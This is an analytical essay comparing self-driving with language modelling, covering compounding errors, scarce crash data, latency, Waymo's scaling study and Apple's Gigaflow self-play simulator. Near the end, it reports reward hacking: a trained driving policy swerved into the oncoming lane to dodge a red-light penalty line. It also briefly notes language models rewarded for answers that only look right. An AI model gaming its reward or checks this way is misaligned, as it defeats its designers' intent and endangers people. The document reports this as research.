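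As an example, take a car that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Suppose that a mistake costs at most five bad steps if the car can recover. (All these figures are invented, and for simplicity the error rate is the same in both columns.)

| Length of drive | Steps (T) | Most bad steps without recovery (eT²) | Most bad steps with recovery (uTe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 600 | 36 | 0.3 |
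| Ten minutes | 6,000 | 3,600 | 3 |

If the system doesn't learn to recover from errors, developers would have to make its errors 120 times rarer to bring the one-minute limit down from 36 to 0.3. That requires about two more nines of reliability per step, or about three more for the ten-minute drive. These are upper limits, and with a constant error rate the one-minute loss would be about half as large. Even so, compounding can make the task require more nines, whatever failure rate society accepts.

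Ross and colleagues tested the theory on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple program learned to steer from the game's images by copying a person. More laps by the same person did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

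Much larger models have the same weakness. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in a simulator. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes, and near-collisions were far more common when it drove than in its training data. After further training with a version of DAgger, its driving score rose by 5.3 points on a standard test and from 22 to 44 on a test with long routes. If errors compound, we would expect a larger gain on long routes, though the tests also differ in other ways.

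The main reply is ArthurB's point that drivers can correct most wrong decisions. But Zhong and colleagues took moments shortly before a collision and asked what an expert program with nearly perfect results on the standard test would have done. In about 30% of cases, its plan still led to a crash, often because it only braked when it also needed to swerve. So u may be small for a drifting car and very large in the last second before an impact.

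### Does text have the same problem?

Language models also run in a closed loop when they write long answers, and one of the first examples of quadratic growth in errors came from sequence prediction. Ross and colleagues describe a case, due to Kääriäinen, in which a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. Suppose a program errs once in 10,000 outputs when it always receives the correct previous output. Over 600 outputs, it would make 0.06 mistakes on average. If it uses its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 17 mistakes.

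Early mistakes probably do less damage in ordinary text than in driving. Ross and colleagues also trained programs to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the guess for the previous letter as a clue. Plain imitation got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the racing game. They explained that an earlier guess affects only a small part of the input, since the image of the next letter stays the same, whereas bad steering in the game changes everything on the screen. A chatbot falls between these cases, because the user's question stays fixed but the model's own answer makes up a growing share of its input.

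The evidence on whether language models' errors compound is mixed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so errors build up much more slowly than they would if every token were equally risky. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then collapses faster than it would if errors were independent. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a false fact in a model's description of a situation. The fact persisted when the model kept building on its own predictions, but its effect faded when the model did not. Patel observed in his conversation with Karpathy that language models can also recover when they notice an error partway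 through an answer and back up.

The quadratic bound may be too pessimistic for both tasks. It uses the average error rate per step, which can be the same for many drives with one mistake each as for a few drives that are bad throughout. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead bound the chance that a drive contains any mistake. They train the policy on the logarithmic loss, the same −ln p that developers use for next tokens. With n recordings and M candidate policies, the chance of any mistake falls to roughly (ln M)/n, however long the drive is. The loss from a drive with a mistake is at most T, so the expected loss grows in proportion to T, even without DAgger.

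Foster and colleagues' result requires that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. They also show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's behavior varies, as it does for both human drivers and writers. In their experiments, though, longer tasks were no harder for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, and text generation gave broadly similar results.

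The form of the actions gives a better theoretical reason to think the two tasks differ. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can choose exactly the right one, whereas a steering angle can take any value in a range and will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems the error of any smooth policy without randomness grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is much worse than quadratic growth. If an error grows by 1% a step (an invented rate), it is about 390 times larger after 600 steps, so a millimetre becomes 39 centimetres. With discrete tokens, the error grows at most polynomially.

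An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems that it can't distinguish using its recordings. Steering that keeps one stable makes the other unstable, so a policy that tries to imitate the expert in both will destabilise at least one.

The theorem describes worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid them. A policy can commit to several actions at once, or it can choose among possible actions with a more flexible kind of randomness, such as diffusion, a technique also used to generate images. In their simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain imitation, and planning four or eight actions at a time helped further. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. The proof assumes that the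 learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, but engineers know very well how a car responds to its steering wheel. They know much less about how a cyclist responds to the car.

Car developers have long used their own remedies. According to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), NVIDIA's early PilotNet system learned to recover from artificially shifted and rotated camera views. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that DAgger is harder to apply to real traffic because an expert has to label the new situations by hand. The paper proposes letting the model drift in simulation and training it to return to the path the human driver took. *Lao Siji* (2026) applies a related method to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. It uses the program's own simulated drives and a teacher path for the program to follow.

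This kind of practice is cheaper for language models. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, check the answers automatically and reward the correct ones, paying only for computing. Driving practice requires either a real car on a street or a simulator in which the other road users behave realistically. If crashes had no consequences, a company could let its cars practise on the street, so part of this expense comes from the safety bar.

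### Where the data comes from

People had already written most of the text that language models learn from. Patel put the training data of Llama 3, a model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens. People already drive too, but their driving leaves no record that a network can learn from unless the car has cameras and a company stores the video. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 had 80,000 hours of driving data for training and testing, from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

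The curse of rarity affects even a collection of this size. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, 80,000 hours of driving covers 2.4 million miles, which would include about eight crashes at the American rate of one police-reported crash per 301,000 vehicle miles. Thalapanane, Senthil Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRAVERSE* that companies also tend to collect data in safe, normal conditions. The researchers recorded how volunteers responded to accidents in a virtual-reality driving simulator.

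Text may cover rare events better than an equally large collection of driving videos. People write more about unusual events, so a two-second crash may produce a police report, several news stories and a court judgment, while nobody describes the thousands of uneventful trips on the same road that day. But a written account of a crash does not contain camera images of it or the steering that would have avoided it.

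However, cars can record passively on a very large scale. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce 80,000 hours of driving in about two hours. If each covered 10,000 miles a year, together they would be in about 33,000 police-reported crashes annually. Tesla's customers already supply driving data this way, so the shortage of data need not be permanent.

More recordings of people do not necessarily solve the problem, as the racing game showed. Drivers who rarely make mistakes provide few examples of how to correct them. A large fleet has an advantage over a single careful expert because its drivers include tired and clumsy people who drift, brake late and recover. Their recordings may provide some of the spread that Simchowitz and colleagues found would limit compounding error. The company still has to find the useful moments, and those moments show what a person did,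 which may differ from what its software needs to do.

Language data has gaps too. Most documents show the finished work without the false starts, and Karpathy told Patel that agents are poor at tasks that go beyond what exists on the internet. In both fields, data is plentiful for common cases and scarce for unusual ones. Developers of self-driving cars have to pay for more of their data themselves than developers of language models do. They would have to do this at any safety bar, although they need the rarest cases only if the bar is high.

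### Deciding in time

A chatbot user can wait ten seconds for a better answer, but a car at 30 miles an hour travels 13 metres every second. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation of what it sees and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. NVIDIA reports that the model took 99 milliseconds from sensor input to planned path in road tests, during which a car at that speed moves 1.3 metres.

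Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, measured a much longer delay. They ran Alpamayo 1, the version NVIDIA released publicly, on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Planning a single path took about four seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 54 metres. Planning six alternative paths took 13.3 seconds. They cut this to 4.1 seconds by having the model reason once for all six and by removing delays in the software. The two teams used different set-ups, so their results do not contradict each other, and together they show that whether this family of models is fast enough to drive depends heavily on hardware and engineering.

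The delay also limits how much a car can reason. On the DGX Spark, Alpamayo 1 wrote about ten tokens a second and usually needed 11 to 20, which took one to two seconds. A chatbot may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers a difficult question. At Alpamayo 1's rate, a thousand would take about 99 seconds. Jeon and colleagues call even four seconds impractical for real-time driving. They add that developers often run such a model alongside a lighter one, and that a slow answer can then be acceptable.

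Responding in time is part of driving, so a car that recognises a turning after passing it has failed even if nobody is hurt. When a language model drives, more processors can't fully remove the delay, because the model writes one token after another and each depends on the last. The time available varies with the operational design domain. In four seconds, a car travels 18 metres at 10 miles an hour and 54 metres at 30.

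The size of the onboard computer is mainly a deployment trade-off. A company could fill the boot with processors if it accepted the expense, heat and loss of range. It could also send the sensor data to a distant data centre, as chatbot companies do with users' questions, but then the car would depend on a mobile connection. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes a traffic jam caused by 20 cars from the driverless-taxi company Cruise that had lost contact with their operations centre. Remote computing would be more attractive if an outage did no harm beyond delaying a trip.

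### What a car cannot see

A driver never has all the relevant information, since a parked van may hide a child and another driver may be about to turn without signalling. Engineers have to allow for this when they train a driving policy. Zhong and colleagues used an expert program that could read every road user's position from the simulator, including those the car's cameras couldn't see. A policy that copied the expert's reactions to hidden pedestrians would learn to brake for no visible reason, so they restricted the expert to what the cameras could show.

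Other people also react to what the car does. IEEE Spectrum reports that in June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn in front of an oncoming Prius. The Cruise car's software predicted that the Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn, and the Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured. The Cruise car's planned path was feasible, and it might have been safe if it had kept going.

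Interactions with other road users are difficult to simulate. In the simulator that NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1, other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the self-driving car does, so a driver who would have given way in reality may hit the car. A simulator whose road users react to the car needs a good model of human behaviour, which is one of the things the developers are trying to learn.

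Conversation involves hidden information too. A chatbot has to work out what a user means from a few words, without seeing their face or knowing what they have already tried. But it can ask, and the user will normally wait and reply in words. A car can edge forward or flash its lights, and has a second or two to interpret the response. This makes negotiation harder on the road at any safety bar, though a quiet motorway requires much less of it than a crowded junction.

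If the difficulty of driving depends on the sensors, as Chinese Room argued, it also differs between companies. Another LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out that Waymo's cars have lidar, so they solve an easier problem than a person who drives by sight. Until shortly before then, Tesla's cars had used 1.2-megapixel black-and-white cameras, which jimrandomh compared to driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. On this view, Tesla's difficulties reveal little about the limits of neural networks, and Waymo's success does not show that a network can drive by sight as people do.

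One reply to jimrandomh blamed the developers' methods instead. The commenter argued that car companies were still joining separate modules with handwritten rules, while language models had improved because developers trained one large network end to end. A car company might reasonably hesitate to do the same, because it is harder to be sure that a single network is reliable. If this is right, the safety bar kept companies from adopting a better method sooner, and some of driving's apparent difficulty comes indirectly from the bar.

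A self-driving car can crash even when its sensors work, because its software can reject correct data. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus that its lidar had detected correctly. Cruise's explanation, as reported by IEEE Spectrum, was that a faulty model had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data. Lidar may solve much of the problem of measuring distance, but it does not show what another driver intends to do.

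### Reasons driving might be easier

A car has very few controls, but that does not make driving easy. A doctor who answers only "operate" or "don't operate" still needs to know a great deal of medicine. Alpamayo-R1 describes a whole driving plan with two numbers for each tenth of a second, one for acceleration and one for how sharply the path curves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Driving is also a narrower subject than a chatbot has to cover, since a chatbot's users may ask about tax law and then want a poem.

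A car can also slow down or stop when its software is unsure. Slowing down gives it more time to decide and makes any collision less severe. IEEE Spectrum notes that developers design cars to stop when the software can't resolve an uncertainty, but that stopped cars have blocked streets, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out. A Waymo car once held up traffic in San Francisco because someone hadn't fully closed its back door. Stopping can also cause a crash, as it did in the Cruise car's left turn. A chatbot has an easier option, since it can say that it doesn't know or ask a question without getting in anyone's way.

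Driving also seems easy because people typically learn it in less than 100 hours. Alpamayo-R1's 80,000 hours of data are more than 800 times that. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine animals' senses and movements and far less time to work on abstract reasoning. We find seeing and moving easy because we inherit brains that are very good at them, so our sense of effort is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

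Moravec's paradox supports the view that driving is intrinsically hard, but it isn't a direct comparison of driving with language modelling. Moravec contrasted perception with games and tests, in which a computer can follow explicit rules. Programmers also struggled for decades to make computers handle everyday language, which people pick up without formal lessons, so by the same reasoning language should be fairly hard for computers too. Computers also do some parts of driving well, such as keeping to a speed limit and planning a route.

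The years before a person learns to drive also count as practice. By age 17, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, slightly more than the 80,000 hours of driving in NVIDIA's collection. By this measure, a driving model does not obviously need more experience than a person, though the two kinds of experience are very different. A child can touch things and test what happens, while a driving model learns mostly from recordings of people driving.

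Language models look worse by the same measure. If a token is three-quarters of a word, 15 trillion tokens of training text are about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Needing a lot of data therefore does not show that driving is the harder task.

Whether a machine can acquire a human driver's head start depends partly on how much of it is inborn. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born, which it can't have learned by practice. He called pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset before any specialized training, a "crappy evolution" that gives the model a comparable starting point. Patel replied that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must mainly supply a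 way of learning. If Patel is right, most of what a 17-year-old knows about the road comes from experience, and a network might learn it from enough video. If more of it is inborn, a driving model has more to catch up on, and its developers gain more by starting with a model that already understands images and text.

### Which arguments depend on the bar

We can separate the difficulty of driving from the safety bar by again assuming that crashes do no harm but passengers still want to arrive. The table applies this assumption to the main arguments on both sides.

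| Argument | What would change if crashes cost nothing | Does it depend on the safety bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors compound, especially in continuous steering | Cars would still leave the road and fail to finish trips | No |
| The car must decide within a fraction of a second | Late decisions would still miss turnings and gaps in traffic | No |
| Other people's intentions are hidden | Cars would still get stuck at busy junctions | No |
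| A car has few controls, and people learn to drive quickly | Nothing | No |
| Recordings contain few near-crashes | Developers could ignore events that happen once in hundreds of thousands of miles | Yes |
| A car can stop when unsure | Stopping would have little value, since carrying on would be free | Yes |
| Cars cannot easily practise on their own mistakes | They could practise on the street, though each hour would still need a vehicle | Partly |
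| The onboard computer is small | Companies could rely on remote computing and accept outages | Partly |
| Good sensors are expensive | Cheaper sensors would be enough for more trips, though not for all | Partly |

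## Experiments on how driving models improve with data and compute

Researchers can measure how fast a driving model improves with more data and computing power by training many models of different sizes and recording their errors, as they have done for language models for years. Waymo has run the largest such study for driving, and it is the closest any experiment has come to a like-for-like comparison with language modelling. In other experiments, simulated cars practise among copies of themselves, which shows how well software can drive when practice costs almost nothing.

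### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo's *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025) reports that the company's models forecast traffic better as training compute grows, following a power law, as language models do. The study used 500,000 hours of driving, far more than any earlier scaling study in the field. Each training example describes a scene in 673 tokens, followed by 176 tokens for the movements the road users made next. The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. It learns to give a high probability p to each movement that actually came next, so its loss is the average of −ln p, the same loss that developers use for text.

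The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer examples, so the best size is an intermediate one, large enough to learn from its examples but small enough to train on plenty of them. The researchers estimated the best size for each budget by fitting a curve to the losses. They described the loss with the usual scaling-law formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples.

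In Waymo's experiments, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63 (give or take 0.08), and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.44 (give or take 0.06). With ten times the compute, the best model would be 4.3 times larger and trained on 2.8 times as much data. Waymo's team borrowed its method from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found in 2022 that a language model and its data should grow at about the same rate. The difference between the two results is modest, given the margins of error.

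The absolute sizes differ much more. At the same compute, the best language model has about 50 times as many parameters as the best driving model. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so the driving model is trained on far more data. The researchers suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. They also note that most driving data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight, which may be why a model needs so much of it.

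Whether this makes driving harder than language modelling depends on whether a developer is shorter of computing power or data. Driving needs a smaller model, which suits the limited computer in a car, but it needs more data, which car companies have to record themselves. Some of that data can come from surrounding traffic. In the study, models trained only on the other road users Waymo's cars had observed could also predict how the Waymo cars themselves would move. Ten miles of observing another vehicle were as useful as two or three miles of recording the company's own car. If a car can track four other vehicles over each mile it drives (an invented figure), their movements roughly double the value of the recording. All the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, however, so miles observed in video from other sources may be less useful.

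In 2020, Henighan and colleagues tested scaling on several kinds of data, including images, video and mathematical problems. The loss followed a power law plus a constant in every case, so finding the same shape in driving is weak evidence that driving is about as hard as language. The best model size for a given amount of compute differed between domains by a factor of 10 to 100, and was largest for language. Driving's small models therefore fit the pattern for domains other than language.

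### The bend in the curve

A pure power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Waymo's losses bent away from the line as compute increased, and the researchers got a much better fit by adding a constant:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞,

where b is negative and L∞ is the loss that more compute would never remove.

The researchers think this floor is more likely to come from the data and training than from a real limit on how well anyone can predict traffic. The models may have gone through a limited dataset too many times, many of the examples overlap, and the scene descriptions leave out much of what a camera would show. A study with richer descriptions might find a lower floor, or none in the same range. A real limit is still possible, because no model can predict with certainty which way a driver will turn at a junction if the driver has not yet decided, just as no model can predict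 a writer's next word with certainty.

Even if prediction error could not fall below some level, that would not set a minimum crash rate. A careful driver who cannot tell whether a van will pull out can slow down enough to be safe either way. The prediction loss penalises that uncertainty whether or not it leads to danger.

### Does a steeper curve mean an easier task?

Waymo's models predicted the paths of the company's own cars better than those of other vehicles, and the predictions for its own cars also improved faster with compute. The researchers concluded that other vehicles are harder to predict, treating a steeper slope as a sign of an easier task. Researchers may not be able to compare the slopes for driving and language in the same way.

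The comparison between predicting Waymo's own car and predicting other vehicles is fairly sound, because the same models predicted both from the same scenes and in the same kind of token. It is less clear what the comparison measures. Waymo knows exactly where its own car was, but it has to estimate the positions of other vehicles from sensor data, and obstacles hide some of those vehicles. The researchers give this as a reason for the difference in loss. Some of the extra difficulty of predicting other vehicles therefore comes from noisy measurements, and better sensors might change the slope even if everyone drove the same way.

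Comparing driving with language adds several more problems. One is that a floor, the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, can make a steep curve look shallow. Suppose the loss is 1 + C^(−0.5), where the floor is 1 and C is compute measured in units of the smallest budget. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss from 2 to 1.1, and fitting a power law without a floor to those two points gives an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5. If a second task had the same true exponent but no floor, the two fitted exponents would differ by a factor of about four.

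How quickly a model appears to improve also depends on the error measure. If its error in metres falls as C^(−0.2), the squared error falls as C^(−0.4), which looks twice as steep. Both measures are reasonable ways to score a predicted path.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how movement is turned into tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, compared several methods by training similar models on the same public dataset from Waymo. With a vocabulary of 2,048 typical movements, the model chose the right token 40.5% of the time. With 169 tokens based on acceleration, measured from each vehicle's own position, it was right 46.0% of the time. Its predictions of position eight seconds ahead also improved, but by only 11%. A loss of 1.5 on motion tokens can't be compared directly with a loss of 1.5 on text tokens, because a motion token is a brief movement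 by one road user and a text token is part of a word.

The scaling studies can therefore show that driving models improve steadily with more resources, and how developers should divide those resources between model size and training data. They cannot show whether driving is harder than language modelling by comparing the two losses. Comparing how steeply loss falls as resources increase could rank the two tasks, but only if researchers first agree on the measure and estimate the lowest achievable loss for each task well.

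### From predicted paths to failed drives

The slope of a failure rate would be more useful, since a safety bar limits failures. To measure this, Waymo's researchers gave their models a route to follow and trained them briefly to drive a single car. This training used 10^15 arithmetic operations for every model, at most about a thousandth of what its earlier training had used. Any differences in driving therefore came mostly from the earlier training.

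Each model then drove in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, while others were models trained to imitate people and could react to the car. Ten times a second, the driving model generated 128 possible paths and the car began following one that was close to the rest, with a preference for paths that made more progress. The researchers adjusted this preference until all the models were about equally assertive, because a less assertive model might otherwise have avoided collisions simply by driving less.

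A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it covered much more or much less of the route than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute rose, and a power law plus a constant fitted the results. Waymo describes the trend as similar to the one for prediction.

Compounding error gave a reason to doubt that better prediction of recorded drives would lead to better driving, since a model can predict recordings well and still handle its own mistakes badly. Several earlier studies had found that scores on recordings were a poor guide to performance in closed loop. Waymo's researchers think those studies compared models that differed in too many ways at once, whereas Waymo's study changed only the scale. Wang and colleagues are more doubtful, and warn that higher accuracy on recordings does not necessarily make a simulated drive safer. In their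 experiments, one way of telling the model where things were slightly increased its average distance from the recorded paths, from 3.13 to 3.18, but reduced the rate at which vehicles left the road from 0.198 to 0.186. The two findings are compatible, because a larger model of the same design may do better on both measures, while a change of design improves one at the expense of the other.

Waymo's test is a limited guide to safety. The researchers chose scenes that were interesting and varied, so the share of failures cannot be converted into failures per mile. A car fails if it waits longer than the human driver did, even when nobody is in danger, but passes if it narrowly misses a cyclist at the usual speed. The thirty-second runs are too short to show whether failures multiply on a long journey. The models also receive objects that other software has already detected, so we can learn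 little from the results about perception, where a fault can be fatal even if the car plans well.

### What one more nine might cost

Anyone who knows the slope and floor of the failure rate can calculate how much compute the next tenfold cut would take. The researchers caution that their compute budgets cover too small a range to establish that failures follow a power law, so any such calculation is only an illustration. The table uses two invented slopes, each with and without a floor. In the rows with a floor, 5% of present failures would remain however much compute a company added. To reach a tenth of today's failures, the company would have to cut the removable ones from 95% of today's total to 5%, a factor of 19 instead of 10.

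The last two columns apply Waymo's growth rates for model size and data, starting from 100 million parameters and 500,000 hours.

| Failures fall as compute to the power | Failures that compute cannot remove | Extra compute for one nine | Model size (parameters) | Driving data (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | None | 100 times | 1.8 billion | 3.8 million |
| −0.5 | 5% of today's | 360 times | 4.1 billion | 6.7 million |
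| −0.2 | None | 100,000 times | 140 billion | 79 million |
| −0.2 | 5% of today's | 2.5 million times | 1.1 trillion | 330 million |

Data need not be the main obstacle. A million cars each recording an hour a day would collect 79 million hours in under three months, though customers' cars may have poorer sensors than Waymo's. Model size is a bigger problem if the slope is shallow, because a car would have to run a 140-billion-parameter network several times a second. A company could reduce the compute needed in the car by training a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends, though training would then take more compute.

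Waymo's team also improved forecasts by having models generate more possible paths. When the number increased from 8 to 1,024, a small model could match a larger one. The gains eventually ran out, and beyond that point a larger model made better use of the same compute. A car can use this method only if it generates the extra paths fast enough.

Every row of the table extrapolates beyond the models and data that Waymo tested. Even the first row requires a further hundredfold increase in compute, almost as large as the whole range of Waymo's compute budgets, and the other rows extend the growth rates much further. The table also assumes that a company improves reliability through scale alone.

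### Smaller datasets and raw sensors

Larger models quickly stop helping when training data is scarce. Wang and colleagues had about 35 million motion tokens. They trained models with 0.8 million to 11.6 million parameters on a tenth of the data, on all of it, and on an artificially varied set eight times as large. The table shows the loss on scenes not used in training.

| Parameters | 10% of the data | All the data | Eight times the data, with variations |
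|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| 3.7 million | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 5.3 million | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 11.6 million | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

On the largest set, the biggest model had begun to memorise its training scenes. Its loss was 1.37 on those scenes but 1.49 on new ones, no better than that of a model less than half its size. Varying old recordings helped the smallest model a good deal but did not replace new driving data. These models are all very small compared with language models, so the result agrees with Waymo's finding that data matters more than size in driving.

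Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the language-model method works for traffic. Next-token training carried over well, but the usual way of marking word order had to be adapted, since vehicles and lanes have positions in space and no natural sequence. With the usual approach, the model's vehicles left the road more often (a rate of 0.208) than with no position information at all (0.198). A version designed for traffic lowered the rate to 0.175.

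All these models start from a list of objects. Models that start from camera images must also learn perception, and the available scaling results for them come from smaller datasets. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained models that handle everything from detecting objects to planning a path, using 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of situation. Performance improved as a power law of the amount of data, both on recordings and in closed-loop tests, and including more rare situations brought large gains. In 2023, Hu and colleagues had found, using 4,700 hours of driving, that a model generates better driving video as its size and compute increase. Perception therefore seems to improve with scale too. These results do not yet show whether it improves more slowly than planning, which we would need to know to tell where the difficulty of driving lies.

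### Learning to drive without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no human recordings. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 simulated worlds, each with up to 150 road users at a time. One small network controls all of them, from trucks to pedestrians, and learns through self-play, which means trial and error among copies of itself. It earns rewards for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and loses them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and rough driving.

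The Apple team gave each road user different weights for these rewards. Some drivers were cautious, others were willing to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. A driver could not see anyone else's weights or destination, so the network had to learn to cope with road users it could not predict. The researchers added to this unpredictability by making up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

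Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the training cost under $8,000. The networks have six million parameters in total.

Difficult manoeuvres took far more practice than easy ones. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a motorway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion they could sometimes change lanes, after 10 billion they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion they all got through reliably. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took a trillion steps. A developer who stopped at a billion might have concluded that the method could not teach merging.

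The researchers also had to deal with the curse of rarity, because most of the simulated driving soon became uneventful. They estimated how much better or worse each action turned out than the network predicted, and discarded the actions that made almost no difference. This removed about 80% of the experience, more than doubled the speed of training, and produced better drivers. Without it, the network did worse on one of the standard tests and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time. Liu and Feng had proposed training on critical moments to address the curse of rarity, and self-play can produce as many of these moments as the developer is willing to simulate.

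After training, the simulated cars drove more than 3 million kilometres (1.9 million miles), or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. American vehicles are involved in a police-reported crash once every 301,000 miles, so the simulated cars went about six times as far. Using Vance's figure of 100 decisions a mile, they had 8.3 nines of reliability per decision, compared with 7.5 for people. So neural networks can reach the reliability that Vance thought was far beyond them, at least in a simulation this simple.

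The comparison makes the software look worse by counting light touches that nobody would report to the police. But the researchers also made the test easier than the training. They removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, set every driver to be cautious, and limited each world to 50 vehicles. They also had the cars perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were and let them decide 15 times a second instead of about three. The average speed was only about 12 miles an hour and, most importantly, every other driver was a copy of the same careful network.

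### Among other drivers

The policy also did well, without further training, in simulators built by other organisations. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic in four cities, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. It also beat the specialist systems on CARLA, whose simulated towns include hazards such as pedestrians who dart into the road, and on Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings. The policy had trained on variations of eight CARLA maps, so the CARLA roads may have partly resembled its training roads, but it had not trained on the real streets in nuPlan or Waymax.

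On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and blamed the policy for five. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle had driven into the car or the scene had begun with a collision already under way. The scenes total 98 hours, so even by the researchers' count the policy caused a collision about every 20 hours. When driving among copies of itself, it had gone 17.5 years without an incident of any kind. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the Waymax scenes contain many merges and turns, and faulty sensor data and odd behaviour by other vehicles contributed to the five collisions. Still, the rates differ by a factor of almost 8,000, or nearly four nines of reliability, which suggests that a good record in one environment guarantees little in another.

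Another team found Gigaflow's results hard to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Their two networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. One was trained on 630 years of experience and the other, a transformer, on 57. Their driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were between 17 and 30, compared with between 92 and 99 for Gigaflow.

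The transformer lost points mainly for breaking rules and failing to finish routes. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did, with 16 such collisions in all. The researchers had not rewarded it for stopping at stop signs, so it usually stopped only for other traffic. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was nobody it needed to give way to, but in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

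The training simulator penalised a car for crossing a painted line while the traffic light was red, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the policy learned to go round it by swerving into the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team examined. In most of the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator did not.

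The experiment shows that avoiding collisions and obeying the law are partly separate problems. A policy can learn to avoid collisions from experience because a crash ends the drive, but its designers have to write down the legal rules correctly. Language-model developers face a related problem when they reward a model for answers that only look right. The experiment does not show how much the extra scale contributed to Gigaflow's results, since the maps, rewards and network designs also differed. Sisask and colleagues found in early trials that larger networks made little difference.

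### What the simulator leaves out

Gigaflow's success makes it harder to argue that deciding how to drive is beyond present methods. In a simple simulation, where the software knew where everything was and could crash any number of times in training, a model with a few million parameters learned to crash less often than humans do, using less than $8,000 of computing. This counts against the view that each tenfold reduction in driving failures must take years.

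Part of the saving came from letting the model learn by crashing in simulation, which the safety bar rules out on real streets. But Gigaflow also runs practice 360,000 times faster than real time, which a real fleet could not do even without the safety bar.

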